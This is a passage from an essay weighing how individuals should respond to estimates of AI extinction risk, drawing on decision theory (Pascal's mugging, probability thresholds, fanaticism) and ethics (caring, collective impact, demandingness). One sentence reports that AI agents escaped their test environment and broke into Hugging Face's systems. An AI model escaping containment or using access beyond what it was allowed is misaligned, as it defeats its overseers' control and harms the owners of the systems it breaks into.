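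A few people have gone further in protest. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for several weeks outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing advanced AI. A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, because it is painful and brings them no personal protection, but it doesn't show whether their belief is correct or whether the protest will change anything.

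These stories are better evidence of what people can do than of what they usually do. Reporters look for a researcher who has abandoned a pension and have no reason to write about those who have not. Business Insider's six subjects all work or have worked on AI safety, and most entered the field because they already worried about the risk. They also explained their choices afterwards, when they may have named only one of several causes. To measure the effect of the belief, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether those who raised their estimates of the risk later changed their plans more than similar people who did not.

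### Three choices compared

A person can compare choices by how much they would lose from each if the catastrophe never came, how much they would gain if it did, and how easily they could reverse it. The figures below are invented but realistic, and ignore tax.

The friend who stopped the pension was paying in £3,000 a year, and the employer was adding £2,000. If the friend stops for ten years, they will have £30,000 more to spend over that time but, at a return of 4% a year after inflation, about £117,000 less at 67. If they valued a pound at 67 as much as a pound now, stopping would be worthwhile only if they had more than a 74% chance of never collecting the money. To catch up from age 50, they would have to save about £4,900 a year more than planned for 17 years.

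A student who leaves a degree two years early and earns £25,000 in each of those years gains £50,000, but loses £320,000 in later pay if graduates in their field earn £8,000 a year more for 40 years. On the same simple reckoning, the student would need about an 84% chance of never receiving the extra pay for leaving to break even. They could lose that pay through extinction or because AI made the degree worthless. Someone who finds Jurković's argument convincing might therefore reach 84% with a p(doom) of 5%, although they would then have to ask whether the job they were leaving for would survive AI.

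The friend who left marketing now earns £35,000 instead of £50,000, a loss of £150,000 over ten years. The benefit goes almost entirely to other people and depends on the friend's chance of making a difference. This comparison can't settle the moral question of whether people ought to accept such a cost for others.

| Choice | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Personal benefit if it is right | Going back |
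|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a pension for ten years | £117,000 less at 67 | Up to £30,000 more to spend first | Easy to restart, expensive to catch up |
| Leaving a degree two years early | £320,000 in lower pay | £50,000 in earnings and two years free of study | Easy after a leave of absence, harder after withdrawing |
| Changing career for ten years | £150,000 in lower pay | Almost none, unless the work is more enjoyable | Easy after a year, harder after ten |

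People who give up the pension or the degree lose so much more if the forecast is wrong than they gain if it is right that a 5% chance of death can't justify either choice. A smaller change would keep most of their options open. A saver could cut contributions only to the lowest level at which the employer still pays its full share, and a student could take a year's leave instead of withdrawing.

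People who worry about needing their retirement savings early may have more access to them than they think. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *no one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that Americans can often withdraw money from a Roth account, which they fund from taxed income, well before they are 59½. British savers generally can't draw on a private pension before 55, or 57 from April 2028, but they can keep some of their savings in an ordinary account. A marketing manager who is unsure about a new career can spend a few months on a part-time project to learn whether they are good at the work before they give up £15,000 a year.

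## When a small chance may rationally be ignored

Nobody can respond to every possible disaster. People eat shellfish and walk under scaffolding without working out the risk, and it would be odd to call them irrational. Some people treat extinction by AI the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether any chance is small enough to ignore when the stakes are enormous, but they mostly disagree about chances far smaller than the ones AI researchers give for extinction.

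### Why every chance might count

The case for never ignoring a small chance comes from expected value, by which any chance matters if the possible loss is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives is as bad, in expectation, as the certain loss of one life.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses two arguments for always choosing the option with the highest expected value. One is that someone who takes thousands of separate gambles will almost certainly average close to the expected value per gamble, so this policy is very likely to be the best in the long run. Insurance companies rely on this averaging. But the argument doesn't apply to extinction, which nobody faces thousands of times. Kosonen adds that it also fails whenever the prize is so unlikely that a person would probably never win it, however often they played.

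The other argument starts from rules about preferences, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone who follows a few such rules chooses as if they were maximizing the expected value of something, which economists call utility. People who break the rules may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, known as a money pump. But utility need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, and Kosonen points out that the standard rules even require it to have an upper limit.

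### The mugger's offer

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines what could happen to someone who accepts expected value without such a limit. A mugger who has forgotten his gun approaches a fictional Blaise Pascal, who thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises a reward in return for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is

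10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days,

and the cost is one day, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A lower probability would not have protected Pascal, because the mugger could have promised more. Pascal's best defence may be to become more sceptical as the promise grows. He already does this with money, giving a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times what is in the wallet, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much. If doubling the promise always at least halved its probability, the mugger would gain nothing by raising his offer. This scepticism makes sense for money, which the mugger may not have, but it is harder to justify for magic, since someone who could grant 1,000 quadrillion days of life could presumably grant twice as many.

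In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the brewery also develops vaccines, and that the price of one more pint would keep its laboratory's electricity on. The descendant gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the vaccine story a chance of one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. If humanity would otherwise have ten quadrillion future lives, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway. Even if he puts the chance of that at 99%, the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

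Balfour's mugger then argues that every ordinary act is a gamble of this kind. Driving to one shop rather than another might cause a collision with an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that equally far-fetched stories count against the other shop. But the stories would have to balance exactly. With so many lives at stake, someone who maximizes expected value would have to let the slightest difference outweigh the price and quality of the groceries.

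### Ignoring anything below a threshold

The obvious solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early eighteenth century to solve a puzzle now called the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. A player who ignored every result with a probability below 1 in 10,000 would count only the first 13 flips and value the game at about $13.

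Kosonen describes three proposals for where to draw the line:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, eighteenth century | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet, eighteenth century | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal judgement, which may vary within reason |

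Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that in cases like the mugging, people who maximize expected utility would very probably end up poor and close to death for nothing. Under his threshold of one in two quadrillion, Pascal can ignore Bostrom's mugger, whose promise has a probability of one in ten quadrillion, but not Balfour's, whose promise has a probability of one in a quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, Pascal could ignore both muggers, but drivers could also go without a seat belt, since the chance of dying on any one car journey is about one in four million.

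### Splitting a risk until it disappears

The seat belt example shows a deeper problem. The size of a probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the friends' 5% chance of extinction consists of 1,000 separate scenarios, each with its own weapon, virus or sequence of events, and that each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. Every scenario falls below Buffon's threshold, so someone who ignored them one by one would ignore the whole 5%.

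Dividing the risk by time has the same effect. The 5% risk over ten years averages about 1 in 71,000 a day, so a person who considered only the day ahead could ignore the danger every day for the whole ten years.

Kosonen suggests that people who discount small probabilities could group outcomes by how good or bad they are. Since all 1,000 scenarios end with everyone dead, they would count as a single outcome with a probability of 5%. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a more careful version called tail discounting. A person orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. This keeps the person from dismissing the risk because it has been divided into unlikely scenarios. To avoid dismissing it because it has been divided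 into days, the person also has to judge the whole decade at once.

Even a careful version of discounting can lead you to pay for something you could have for free. Suppose, as an invented example, that you ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, and there is a 1-in-100 chance that tomorrow you will have to choose between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million. Tomorrow you would take the gamble, because its chance of success would be above your threshold and it would save 1,000 lives in expectation. But today, planning to take the gamble gives only a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving the million, which you ignore, so you would rather save the one. You would therefore pay for a device that forces you to save the one, although you could save that person tomorrow for nothing. Kosonen thinks money pumps like this may be among the most challenging problems for every version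 of discounting.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) points out that people who ignore improbable events also ignore the differences between them. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would see no reason to spend a penny on reducing the chance of extinction from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 billion. They would also be indifferent between a 1-in-20,000 chance of one death and the same chance of a million deaths.

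The threshold is also hard to defend. If value has no upper limit, a large enough reward outweighs any ordinary good when its probability is just above the threshold, but is ignored when its probability is just below. Kosonen notes that a vague threshold would reduce this problem somewhat. The problem seems less serious than the splitting problem, since people accept many limits that could reasonably have been set elsewhere, such as speed limits.

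### The case for accepting tiny chances

Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that a tiny chance of a vast good can always be better than a modest good that is certain. More precisely, for any probability ε above zero and any value *v*, there is a value *V* so large that a chance ε of *V* is better than *v* for certain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts this view and describes a donor with $2,000 who can either pay for bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Under expected value theory, funding the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

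Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he doubts that intuitions about such numbers deserve much trust. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. The insurance experiments, in which people offered about the same premium against risks that differed a hundredfold, also support him. This evidence weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism, but it gives no reason to think fanaticism is true.

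His argument for fanaticism relies on the strange results of rejecting it. One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that the total value of the world has an upper limit, so that each extra good life adds less as the total approaches it. The value of saving a life today would then depend on how many good lives there have already been, including in ancient Egypt. A donor might have to research ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, although no donation can affect the people who lived there.

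### A paradox with no cheap solution

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story about someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks like an excellent deal. But after about 693 of them the ticket is as likely to fail as to work, and after 50,000 the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

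Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they think every exchange is worthwhile, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical. Someone who refuses an exchange is timid, because at that point they believe no number of extra years could make up for a 0.1% cut in the probability. The only other possibility is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the rule about A, B and C.

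Beckstead and Thomas give an argument against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers redesign it so that when it works it nearly always saves 10,000, but one time in a hundred it saves only 999. The new machine seems clearly better. Each further redesign multiplies the usual number by ten and loses one more life in the rare bad case. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody in the bad case. If every redesign was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. Yet a timid person may have to deny this, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

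Recklessness has problems too. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, to any finite good, so Pascal's original argument for believing in God would outweigh everything else in their life. Even the principles that seem to support fanaticism conflict when the possible rewards have no limit. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the ethics of huge numbers "deeply weird and full of surprises".

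Not everyone thinks these problems should change how people live. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the more plausible ways of rejecting fanaticism escape some of the objections, and that fanatics also face the rest. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If Tarsney is right, two people who agree about all the probabilities and values could respond differently to a very small chance and both be rational.

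### How far AI is from the thresholds

A 1% chance of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's threshold and about 1,450 times Condorcet's. The friends' 5% is 500 times Buffon's. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's lowest median, 0.08% by 2030, is eight times Buffon's. Yann LeCun's figure, below 0.01%, is the only estimate reported here that Buffon would have ignored. So a person can reject fanaticism completely and still have no reason to ignore a 5% chance of extinction.

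People often take smaller risks seriously. Many 40-year-old parents buy life insurance against a yearly risk of death about half as large as the one the friends attribute to AI, and this is generally considered prudent rather than a case of Pascal's mugging.

Pascal's mugging is more relevant to what one person can do about the catastrophe. A one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but about two million times Monton's. Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for caring about the far future, but may affect which efforts are worth making.

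### Price's low bar

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2024) replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the journal's editors overlooked a basic principle of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The philosopher Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in its booster rockets could fail in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price proposes the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.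 That rate is about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and a 1% risk is 100,000 times higher.

It is unclear how much the probability that may be ignored should fall as the harm grows. If a plane carrying 150 people has a 1-in-10-million chance of a fatal crash, the expected loss is 0.000015 lives per flight. An event that would kill 8.3 billion people has the same expected loss if its probability is about 1 in 550 trillion. Nobody could demonstrate that a powerful new technology is that safe, so a strictly proportional rule would prohibit almost any technology that someone could connect with extinction. Price recognizes this objection and compares it to Pascal's mugging. He answers that people have to rely on experts to decide which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His answer is convincing for estimates of 1% or more, which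 are too high to ignore under any of these standards.

But taking a risk seriously is different from making sacrifices because of it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency departments accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. This is reasonable because most false alarms lead only to a few tests and some lost time for the patient. Much more is lost if a false alarm leads a person to give up a career, or a government to halt research that might have cured diseases. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the risk from AI, but it doesn't determine how much anyone should give up to reduce it.

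### When a probability has little evidence behind it

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor can accept everything Price says about large harms and still object that no validated method produced the 1% or the 5%. If they are right, comparing these figures with a threshold achieves little, because anyone inventing a figure can make it large enough to exceed the threshold.

Price considers a similar objection and replies that AI differs from the shuttle only in degree. NASA had no large statistical trials of shuttle launches either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference is large. As Price acknowledges, the engineers who warned about Challenger had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Nobody has yet built an AI that could kill everyone, and the median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys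 doubled between 2023 and 2024.

People can allow for such doubts by reducing an estimate according to how much they trust its source. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the people who say 5% are right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Their estimate should then be 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which is still 50 times Buffon's threshold. To get below that threshold, they would have to think there is less than a 1 in 500 chance that those people are right.

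This calculation can be misused, however. Anyone who gave a 10% chance to every prediction of the end of the world would spend their life preparing for one doomsday after another. Pascal made a similar mistake when he let the mugger press him into naming a probability, then treated it as though he had evidence for it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. The advice is sensible because an offer that seems vastly better than every alternative is more likely than an ordinary offer to rest on a mistake. A cautious person should reduce an estimate more when there is less evidence for it.

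A warning deserves less trust if the opposite story is just as plausible. The mugger gives Pascal no more reason to expect a reward from paying than to expect a disaster. The case about AI is less evenly balanced. AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and a fair estimate of its overall effect on human survival has to include that. But many AI researchers find the arguments for danger credible, and one step in those arguments has already happened. AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The claim that an AI could go on to defeat all human resistance is still conjecture. It would be reasonable to trust the researchers' figures much more than 1 part in 500, but much less than completely.

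A cautious person can also work with a range instead of a single figure. If the friends thought the risk over ten years was somewhere between 0.5% and 20%, they could check each decision at both ends. Stopping the pension would break even only at a 74% chance of never collecting it. Even 20% is far below that, so they don't need a better estimate to decide about the pension. When a decision changes within the range, they have a reason to look for more evidence or take a step they can undo, rather than treat the middle figure as a measurement.

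## Whether caring about the risk obliges a person to act

The friend who keeps the pension can agree that a 5% chance of extinction is too high to ignore, say they care about it, and still change nothing. The other friend might answer that nobody who really cared could live as before. This accusation confuses what caring is with what people owe one another.

### What caring involves

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The importance of what we care about* (1982) that caring about something is different from wanting it or believing it is valuable. People who care about something lose when it suffers and gain when it does well. Caring also has to last. Someone can want a cigarette for ten seconds, but caring about a daughter means letting her interests guide what they do over time. In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt treats love as a kind of caring and describes it as "a configuration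 of the will", more than a feeling or a belief.

Later philosophers, including David Shoemaker and Agnieszka Jaworska, give emotion a larger role in caring. On their accounts, someone who cares about a person tends to be afraid when that person is in danger and relieved when the danger passes. A tendency doesn't have to show all the time. For example, a sleeping father still cares about his son. So a person can care about extinction without feeling anxious or doing anything about it today.

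On either account, people who care will act if they see something useful they can do without giving up too much, and nothing more important competes with it. Suppose a reliable organization could cut the risk from 5% to 4% if the friend gave up one weekend. If the friend didn't care, they would find an excuse, but if they cared and had just never seen anything useful to do, they would gladly give up the weekend. They might also agree that it was worth a weekend, intend to help and keep putting it off. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for acting against one's own better judgement.

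Nobody makes such offers, so an observer can't tell the three people apart, but different things would help them. A weak-willed person may need a plan for when and how to act, like those that raised petition signing in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Someone who sees nothing useful to do needs evidence that some action would work.

Frankfurt also held that whatever a person cares about is therefore important to them. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) objects that caring about something can keep people from seeing what is really important to them. A person absorbed in a career might not notice how much more their family's survival matters to them. The objection applies equally to someone who spends every evening trying to prevent extinction and hardly sees the children they hope to protect.

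Caring doesn't create a moral duty by itself. A man who cares about a football club does nothing wrong by missing a match. People also have duties to those they don't care about, and a driver who feels nothing for strangers must still brake for them. So if the friend doesn't care about extinction, that doesn't settle whether they have done anything wrong. What they owe other people depends on what they could achieve and what they would have to give up.

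### One chance in a billion

Take again the invented case of an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The person who does it becomes safer by a thousandth of a micromort, which is 1/250 of the risk of a single car journey in the seat-belt study. In recent years the US Department of Transportation has valued each death prevented at about $13 million when deciding whether safety measures are worth their cost. At that rate, the person's own gain is worth

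$13,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.3 cents.

Counting a partner and two children brings it to about five cents. But the act also protects everyone else, and in expectation it saves 8.3 lives. If the act takes an evening, self-interest gives almost no reason to do it, while concern for others may give a strong one. Two people could therefore agree about every probability and act differently because one is more selfish. The more selfish one might be acting wrongly but wouldn't be mistaken about the odds.

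People serve their own interests better by preparing for smaller disasters. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on this, then going back to preventing the bad outcomes.

Whether one in a billion is realistic depends on the act. Suppose a million people write to their representatives about AI. Together the letters have a 10% chance of producing a law, and the law would cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Then the average letter lowers the risk by

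0.10 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹.

These inputs are guesses, and they leave out the possibility that a law does harm, for instance by driving AI development to countries with fewer safeguards. If the letters also had an 8% chance of producing a law that raised the risk by one point, the average letter would save 1.7 lives in expectation instead of 8.3. That would still be a large benefit for an evening's work. Some philosophers think the estimate is too high, because one letter may have far less effect than the average across a million.

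### Does one person make a difference?

Climate change raises the same problem. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a drive just for fun. He surveys a range of moral principles and concludes that no defensible one obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. Climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. But he allows that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who don't waste it deserve praise.

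Sinnott-Armstrong would rather people pressed their governments to act. His own argument makes this advice hard to defend, since one letter about climate policy seems to make as little difference as one drive. The difficulty is worse with AI, because most people have no activity like driving to give up, and most of what they could do is political.

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher orders another crate each time sales reach a multiple of 25, so most purchases change nothing. For a customer who doesn't know the day's sales, there is a 1-in-25 chance that the final total will be a multiple of 25, in which case not buying would have spared 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.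 If the crates held 100, the chance would be a quarter as large and the effect four times as large, so the expected effect would be the same. Peter Singer made a similar argument in 1980, treating a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as equal to the certainty of saving ten.

Kagan accepts an exception for a customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day. That customer's purchase would be the 67th and would change nothing, so a consequentialist would have no objection to it unless it influenced other shoppers.

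In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) thinks people often know enough to be close to that exception. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One more sale could in theory trigger a larger print run, but the chance that sales land exactly at that threshold is far below 1 in 5,000. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have similar buffers, which absorb small changes in demand. He compares these supply chains to an election in which one candidate has a reliable lead.

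The chance that one vote decides an election also depends heavily on what the voter knows. Suppose a million other people vote, and each has an independent 50% chance of choosing candidate A. The chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 1,250. If each has a 51% chance instead, a tie becomes almost impossible, at about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But nobody knows the probability that exactly. If a voter knows only that A will get between 450,000 and 550,000 votes, and treats every total as equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the 1 in 1,000,000 found by dividing one by the number of voters.

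So Budolfson is right that one can't assume the average, but the true chance may be higher as well as lower. A letter to a politician who has promised to oppose every AI law is like a vote in an election with a known winner, while a letter to an undecided politician before an unpredictable vote is more like a vote in the close election. His criticism is therefore a reason to look for decisions that are still open. Richard Chappell argues in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) that if someone can't help, a moral theory is hardly at fault for implying that they needn't try.

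### Helping and doing one's share

Julia Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that people can have a reason to act that doesn't depend on making a difference. She uses an example from Derek Parfit in which 10,000 men suffer from thirst in a desert and 10,000 people nearby each have a pint of water. Any pint they give goes into a cart and is shared equally among the men. One more pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel. Yet if everyone kept their pint for that reason, the men would get nothing.

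Nefsky answers that a pint can help even if it makes no difference by itself. Andrea Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that for an act to help in this way, it must be possible that the good outcome fails partly because too few people act, and also possible that it happens partly because enough do. Bailing out a sinking ship doesn't help if the pumps are certain to save it anyway. A letter about AI could help as long as nobody knows whether there will be enough public pressure, and pressure might affect what governments do.

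Asker replies that the account fails by the standards Nefsky applies to other theories. One of these is that a reason to act should be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. This is a serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to spend an evening writing a letter. Knowing that the letter could help doesn't tell them whether it is worth writing. They also need some estimate of how much it might achieve.

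Kagan and Nefsky also disagree about whether there is always a point at which one more contribution changes the outcome. Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current to notice. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all are on. Kagan infers that the victim's answer must change at some switch. Nefsky rejects the argument, but Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the best theories of vagueness support Kagan's conclusion. The dispute matters less for extinction than for thirst or pain, because extinction either happens or doesn't.

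Other philosophers say that people should do their share whatever it achieves. Christopher Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint project becomes a joint author of its result. Nefsky asks why adding a pint of water that does no good would count as taking part in relieving thirst. If the answer is that it expresses solidarity, holding up a supportive banner would do just as well, so solidarity can't explain why anyone should give water.

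Garrett Cullity argues that if a group ought to prevent some harm, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the rest. This argument fits AI risk reasonably well, because everyone alive would benefit from a lower risk of extinction and only a few people are working on it. But it doesn't settle how large one person's share of the work is.

### How much morality can ask

In 1972 Singer compared people who ignore a distant famine with someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond rather than get their own clothes muddy. He proposed that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. An evening is not comparable to eight lives, so if the one-in-a-billion estimate is right, Singer's principle requires the person to write the letter. It then requires another evening's work, and another, until the next would mean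 sacrificing something about as important as the good it would do.

Many philosophers object that a moral theory can't be right if it demands that much. Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests extra weight when deciding what to do. David Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that the objection can't be fundamental. Suppose one person will die without a kidney and another has two healthy ones. Requiring the donation places a heavy burden on the donor, but not requiring it allows the patient to die. Anyone who calls only the first requirement demanding already assumes that the harm a theory requires people to accept matters more than the harm it allows. Sobel is right that this assumption needs a separate defence, although many people would willingly defend it.

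Liam Murphy argued in 2000 that people need do only what would be required of them if everyone did their share. As an invented example, suppose that $100 billion a year would make AI much safer and that the world's billion richest adults split the bill. Each would owe $100 a year, no matter how few of the others paid. This limit is easy to meet, but it has an uncomfortable implication. If two adults find two children drowning in a pond and one adult walks away, Murphy's view implies that the other need save only one child, which hardly anyone believes.

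In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that everyone has a duty to make other people's happiness one of their aims, but may choose whom to help, when and how much. On this view, a person who volunteers at a hospice and does nothing about AI may have done nothing wrong. This freedom has limits, because someone who always plans to start helping next year has not adopted the aim.

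These disagreements matter most for large sacrifices, such as giving up a career. The demandingness objection is a good defence for refusing a sacrifice of that size, but a poor one for refusing to give up an evening.

### Other causes and special skills

Even someone who accepts Singer's principle must ask what else the same effort could do. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated in recent years that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, or about £4,000. The friend who left marketing is giving up £150,000 in pay over ten years, and could have saved about 37 lives by staying and donating that money. A career change with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save only eight lives in expectation. The chance would have to be about 4.5 in a billion to match the donations.

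The friend's real chance could be much higher. If 10,000 people working full time together cut the risk by one percentage point, each would reduce it by an average of one in a million, or 8,300 lives in expectation. The friend's work could also have no effect, or increase the risk if it backfired. Researchers have tested bed nets in randomized trials and counted the deaths, but nobody can run such a trial on preventing extinction. People who count future generations will favour work on AI more strongly, while people who ignore chances below some threshold may give it no weight. A well-informed person could reasonably choose to work on malaria instead.

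A person's skills can greatly change the estimate. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, suggests an independent body to test the latest models and publish the results, better legal protection for whistleblowers, and agreed "red lines" with an off-switch. A lawyer who drafts technology regulations could do far more for these measures than an average letter-writer. Under Singer's principle, the lawyer would therefore be obliged to do more. Kant's latitude would still let the lawyer choose another cause, though that choice is harder to defend if hardly anyone else can do the work.

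### People who build AI

People who develop advanced AI may be creating the danger, whereas most people are at worst failing to prevent it. In ordinary morality, the duty not to endanger others is stricter than the duty to help them, and the latitude Kant allows applies only to helping. The billions of people at risk have also not agreed to the risk. If a researcher's work raised the probability of extinction by one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would rise by about eight, and donating to charity would not obviously make up for that.

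Some researchers answer that if they left, somebody else would do the same work. If they knew this for certain, they would be like the customer who buys the 67th chicken, and Kagan's argument would give them no reason to refuse the job. Bernard Williams challenged this reasoning in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A weapons laboratory offers him a job that will otherwise go to someone more enthusiastic. A utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams thought this ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

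Researchers who work on safety inside an AI company have a better defence, because they are trying to lower the risk. Neel Nanda has said he would leave if he did not believe his work lowered it, which is the right kind of condition to set. But anyone with a large salary has a motive to keep believing that their work helps. Employees could make the condition more convincing by writing down what evidence would change their minds and asking someone outside the company to hold them to it.

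### The case for living normally

In his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*, the novelist C. S. Lewis tells readers to live as they would have lived when plague came to London almost every year. He argues that they were already going to die, and that the bomb has only added another way to die. If it comes, he says, they should be doing "sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing darts.

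Lewis's argument is only partly convincing when applied to AI. The friends' estimate would roughly triple their yearly risk of death, which is more than his "one more chance" suggests. And although everyone in London during the plague was certain to die eventually, humanity was not certain to die out. Lewis is more persuasive on what fear does to people. He urges them not to let bombs dominate their minds and never to put survival first, not even the survival of the species, because survival is worth having only by honourable and merciful means. This would rule out lying or violence to prevent extinction, but not writing a letter alongside ordinary tasks such as bathing the children. His confidence also draws on a Christian faith that many readers don't share.

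A person can have a duty to help without being obliged to feel terrible. Even Nate Soares warns against living in dread. In *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays he began in 2015, he argues that guilt is a poor source of motivation and that people do better when they act from what they care about. He advises them not to match their mood to the state of the world, since someone who tries to may stay grim for decades without doing better work.

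Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organization that teaches reasoning skills, gives more practical advice in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). She thinks the right response depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to solve a problem, but a person with a year will achieve more by sleeping as usual. She would not be surprised if the period of greatest danger from AI came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty.

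It also matters whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Salamon thinks nobody has such a clear solution for AI. She therefore recommends keeping up hobbies and friendships, and building abilities that would be useful in many situations, such as scientific knowledge, honesty and practice at working in groups. She has seen people exhaust themselves in machine-learning internships chosen more or less at random, and she thinks this is not worth it.

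Salamon relies on personal observation and says so. She admits that the opinion she finds hardest to justify is that people should not put off romance or having children because of AI. Her advice also depends on how little anyone knew about what would help, so it would be weaker if a measure such as independent testing proved effective. She was also writing for people who already worked too hard on the problem, so her warning about burnout is no excuse for someone who has never spent an hour on it.

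### What the views would ask of one reader

Consider a nurse who has two children and two free evenings a month. The nurse accepts the 5% estimate and thinks a letter to a politician has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Applied to this case, the views give different answers:

| View | What it would ask of the nurse |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Nothing that lowers the risk for everyone, but perhaps some emergency supplies |
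| Sinnott-Armstrong's argument | No duty to write, though writing may deserve praise |
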